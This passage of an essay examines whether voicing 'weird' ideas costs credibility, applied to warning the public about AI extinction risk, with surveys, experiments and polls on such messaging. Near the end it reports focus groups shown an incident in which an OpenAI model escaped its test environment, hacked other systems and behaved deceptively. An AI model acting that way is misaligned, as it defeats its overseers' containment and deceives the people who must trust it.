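If r is 0.8, she does best with four or five ideas. If r is 0.5, a second idea gains her nothing, and below that it does harm. So if the ideas are equally important, Wildeford's advice is right only when each extra idea loses her at least half her audience. When one idea matters far more than the rest, adding a less important one is much harder to justify. Someone who thinks that preventing extinction matters a hundred times more than open borders should mention open borders only if doing so loses her less than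 about 1% of her listeners.

### Idiosyncrasy credit

A reader told Wildeford that social psychologists already had a name for his idea, idiosyncrasy credit. *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (Hollander, 1958) defines it as how far a member can depart from a group's expectations before the group punishes her. Members earn credit by being good at whatever the group does, by being likeable or important elsewhere, and by conforming early on. They lose it through odd behaviour or poor performance, and the group stops regarding someone as a member once her balance reaches zero. Hollander argued that leaders seem both to uphold a group's norms and to change them because they conform first and use the credit later.

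This theory supports earning credit more than rationing it. People can earn more credit, and they have a separate supply in each group. Hollander also thought that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same behaviour. He warned that credit does not necessarily bring influence, so a group may tolerate an eccentric and still ignore her. A leader can lose status by being cautious when the group expects something new. By that reasoning, an AI specialist whose audience expects a frank opinion could damage her standing by being vague.

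Hollander's paper presents a theory and reports no experiment. He acknowledged that treating a whole group as holding a single balance of credit for each member was only an approximation. The theory also mainly describes people who deal with one another face to face, whereas most people who see a book in a shop have never met its author.

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which one dissenter made others more willing to disagree, are a little more encouraging. In interviews afterwards, participants reported feeling strong camaraderie with the dissenter but denied that he had influenced them. But the majority was obviously wrong, which made the dissenter easy to believe.

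### Hanson's advice to eccentrics

Robin Hanson had given similar advice, with a good argument that doesn't depend on how other people react. *How to be Radical* describes founders who have a radical product and also experiment with pay, working hours, office design and software tools. Any one of these experiments can fail and ruin the product. He advised being radical about a few related things and conventional about the rest.

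Hanson was more optimistic about how other people would react. He argued in *Dear Young Eccentric* that those who care about ideas overestimate how much others care, so a person with ordinary manners can get away with very strange theories. The successful eccentrics he knew arrived on time, met deadlines, dressed modestly and did not press their theories on people who weren't interested. The economist Bryan Caplan gave much the same advice in *A Non-Conformist's Guide to Success in a Conformist World* (2014), recommending small acts of conformity, such as deferring to one's boss, to gain freedom in larger matters.

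One of Hanson's commenters quoted an example from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to rent time on a computer in New York. Hamming wore western clothes there and suspected that he was waiting longer than other customers. He measured the delays and found that he was right. The secretaries who filled free slots did not think he looked like a serious customer, and he got much better service once he changed his clothes.

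The writer Gwern applied the same principle to prose in *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, proposing that the stranger an essay's content is, the plainer its form should be. Gwern thought that Bostrom, who wrote in an academic style from a post at Oxford, had attracted far less mockery than Yudkowsky for writing about many of the same ideas. Gwern had only a few examples, and conceded that readers might simply dislike unpopular theories, however plainly written.

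Almost all of this evidence comes from people who succeeded. None of them could say how many polite, punctual eccentrics nobody ever listened to.

### Why the budget is not fixed

Readers of Wildeford's post objected most often to the words "set amount". One argued that weirdness is a drawback like any other, which people should accept when the benefit is large enough. Others pointed out that allies can share their standing, as when the academic prestige of Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees made Yudkowsky's arguments more respectable.

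The harm from voicing a strange opinion also depends on the audience. One commenter could discuss open borders freely with students, but many of his other acquaintances were Christians, who refused to consider freezing the dead. With some listeners a strange opinion even helps, because it suggests that the speaker thinks for herself. Another commenter noted that many of the movement's most valuable early supporters, including the programmer Jaan Tallinn, judged ideas mainly by their content. A speaker who hid her odder views to please the average person might have bored the few people able to help most. In the calculation above, r can be greater than 1 for such listeners.

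Commenters disagreed about whether one person's weirdness helps or hurts her allies. One thought that vegans make vegetarians look moderate, so every movement benefits from having some extremists. *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk* argues that extreme talk about AI makes all effective altruists look weird and reduces their influence. Both effects are plausible, and extremists probably help moderates only when the public can tell the two apart, and hurt them otherwise.

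An idea can also become normal faster than people expect. Wildeford listed basic income as a weird idea in 2014. By 2016 the Swiss had voted on it and rejected it, Finland was preparing a trial, and 64% of Europeans in one survey said they would vote for it. Keeping quiet about basic income to save weirdness points would therefore have saved fewer than expected.

Emery Cooper described a more personal harm from the idea of weirdness points. She had always been rather weird and afraid that people would dislike her for it, but took comfort that her real goals did not depend on being liked. She lost that comfort once each odd thing she did seemed to harm the movement as well, and she became less confident and more afraid to act. She thought the advice was still useful for people who work in politics, but doubted that the community was better off for spreading it.

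Another commenter objected that "weird" combines several judgements. Listeners may think a speaker unserious because of her clothes, unrealistic because no parliament would pass her policy, or untrustworthy because she believes too many unlikely things. Dressing better would address only the first. The last may be a reasonable inference about how she forms her beliefs, and if so, hiding some of them withholds useful evidence from her listeners.

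Wildeford partly reversed himself in 2022, writing that people had taken the post more seriously than he intended and that he was unsure whether it had done more good than harm. Effective altruism had lacked credibility in 2014, but he thought it now had enough for "keeping EA weird". He saw its weirdness as an asset because it drew attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. This fits Hollander's theory well, since the movement had earned credit that it could begin to use.

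### The 2022 proposal to sound normal

*EA can sound less weird if we want it to*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about how to word strange ideas, whereas Wildeford had mostly discussed which ones to voice. It recommends that people who talk about AI begin with everyday failures, in which a system carries out a request in a way its user never wanted. They can save the machine that turns the whole world into paperclips for later, or omit it. Pandemics could be described as a "highest priority" because they might kill hundreds of millions of people, without mentioning extinction. To counter scope insensitivity, the post also suggests charts that show how many people might live in the future.

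Scope insensitivity makes it tempting to soften claims about extinction. A pandemic that killed all 8 billion people would cause 20 times as many deaths as one that killed 400 million. If feelings about death tolls grow as slowly as they did in the experiment on wars, with an exponent of 0.32, extinction would feel only about 2.6 times as bad (20^0.32 ≈ 2.6). A speaker who describes the smaller pandemic therefore loses much less emotional force than the difference in deaths would suggest, and her story is easier to believe.

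A listener who hears a milder version of the claim may support the wrong remedy. A commenter on the proposal listed measures that would help with milder AI failures, such as keeping a simple backup system ready, banning autonomous weapons, or returning to programs that follow a list of rules. He thought most of these would do little to prevent extinction. He guessed that only about 50 people in the world could make AI risk sound less weird without changing the claim. Another participant replied that the milder version might still be a useful first step for people who would have dismissed the strange one.

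Softening can mislead people even when every sentence is true. One commenter argued that a speaker should not share information she expects to make her listener's beliefs less accurate. For example, if she talks only about how recommendation algorithms affect politics, her listener will conclude that effective altruists are slightly worried about those algorithms, when many of them were "extremely freaked out" about AI. The proposal also warned against defending a mild claim while holding a stronger one, and its charts do not have this problem.

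A speaker can make an argument easier to accept without hiding its conclusion. In a comment on *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk*, the blogger behind Nintil recommended using premises that are more plausible than the conclusion. A speaker could start with familiar facts about software that does the wrong thing, go through each further step, and then say openly that she thinks AI could kill everyone. This takes longer than a slogan, but it lets sceptical listeners see exactly where they disagree.

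### A title that states the conclusion

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its conclusion in the title. The claim is about what would happen if someone built artificial superintelligence, not whether anyone will. This directness matches Yudkowsky's earlier advice to defend a high estimate of the risk openly. It also avoids the problems of the 2022 proposal, because no reader could think the book's authors want better recommendation algorithms.

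Bluntness of this kind also has a drawback, because the title makes a much stronger claim than readers need to accept to want strict precautions. Someone who thinks that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone has ample reason to want such precautions.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, predicted that the title would attract attention but that most of the public would then dismiss it, because people become defensive when reminded of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They added that people already worried about AI are poor judges of such messages, because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

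The paper supports these reasons with general psychological research and does not test the title itself. It also discusses an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which portrayed nuclear war and, in the paper's view, succeeded in changing public opinion. The paper's explanation is that the danger was not remote from experience, because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

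### The Harvard survey

The most direct evidence about the book's argument comes from a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared anonymous estimates from before and after the event of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

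Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed both surveys in a way that let the researchers match them. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The table groups them by how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Did not change it | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
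| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The rise in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next. The average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people stayed in the same range. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about two people. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%.

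The experts' answers are weak evidence. Only two people lowered their estimates. Even if a quarter of all such experts would raise theirs after a talk like this, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in eighteen. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated Kestin's counterarguments, such as the idea that systems trained on human writing might understand human values unusually well. Experts may also have already heard everything Soares had to say.

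Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers after about an hour. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that newcomers had not yet learned to find flaws in such arguments, which was Scott Alexander's reason for distrusting his own reaction to persuasive books.

The sample was far from typical, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the questions differed slightly. There was no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the case they had just heard, even anonymously. Both researchers had been on stage, and one of them had written the book. The survey shows that people willing to attend the talk were more worried after it, but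 not whether a gentler title or talk would have worked better or drawn a different audience.

### Experiments with headlines and arguments

Random assignment removes some of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw items about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in style.

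The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are clear but modest, given that participants had just read five alarming items.

Critics of extinction warnings have long feared that they distract people from harms that AI already causes. The experiments found no consistent sign of this. In the second, extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people less concerned about present harms, at least for the length of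 a survey. The two issues could still compete for newspaper space and legislators' time.

Another result looks like scope insensitivity. When participants in the third experiment rated how large the impact would be if each outcome occurred, they gave existential catastrophes about the same score as present harms. They couldn't rate extinction as thousands of times worse than biased software on a ten-point scale, but they could have given it a higher score.

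Full arguments can have a different effect from headlines. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which about 570 people estimated the risk from very advanced AI, read one of several arguments about it, and estimated the risk again. In the first poll, participants lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them, even though many of those who lowered them called the argument fairly compelling. The researchers came to blame the counterarguments they had listed beneath each argument. If they are right, an honest presentation that includes the main objections can leave readers less worried. The Harvard audience also heard objections and became more worried, but the book's author was there to answer them.

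Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but not trust in whoever gave the warning. Weirdness points are supposed to be about that trust, so the largest experiment on extinction messages did not test the theory.

### Agreeing with a warning and ranking it high

Polls about AI extinction give very different impressions depending on the kind of question. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. As Kestin and Soares report, 70% did, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates a year later. Respondents could agree with the statement without giving anything up or saying what should receive less attention in return.

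Fewer people think of AI without a prompt. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Many people who agree with the statement had probably not considered the question before a pollster asked it. They may also doubt that the danger is close. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey quoted in *Effective AI Outreach*, 22% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten.

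In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement with AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in this and other polls were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Coleman and colleagues found the same gap for extinction in general.

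Politicians deciding what to work on need to know how voters rank issues, because voters rarely punish anyone for neglecting an issue they rank near the bottom. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore tested which messages might move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

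This result is a serious warning for anyone planning a mass campaign about extinction, but it has limits. The method measures which messages people prefer, not whether a message changes beliefs or leads anyone to sign a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower a theme's average considerably, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious reason to favour a particular one.

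More recent focus groups suggest that a concrete event can make extinction sound less like fiction. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to American conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, many were horrified, and dangers they had dismissed now seemed plausible.

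The second script also admitted that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and it changed some other arguments, so the incident may not account for the whole result. There was also no control group. But the finding helps explain the conservatives' reaction. Prestigious speakers can persuade only people who find them credible, while a description of something that has already happened depends less on who gives it.

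Participants in both rounds supported specific rules, such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a switch to turn systems off in a crisis. In the first round they did so whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want only these rules may therefore not need to persuade anyone that everyone could die. Those who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence are asking for a far greater sacrifice, and it is hard to see how they could justify it to voters without saying what they fear.
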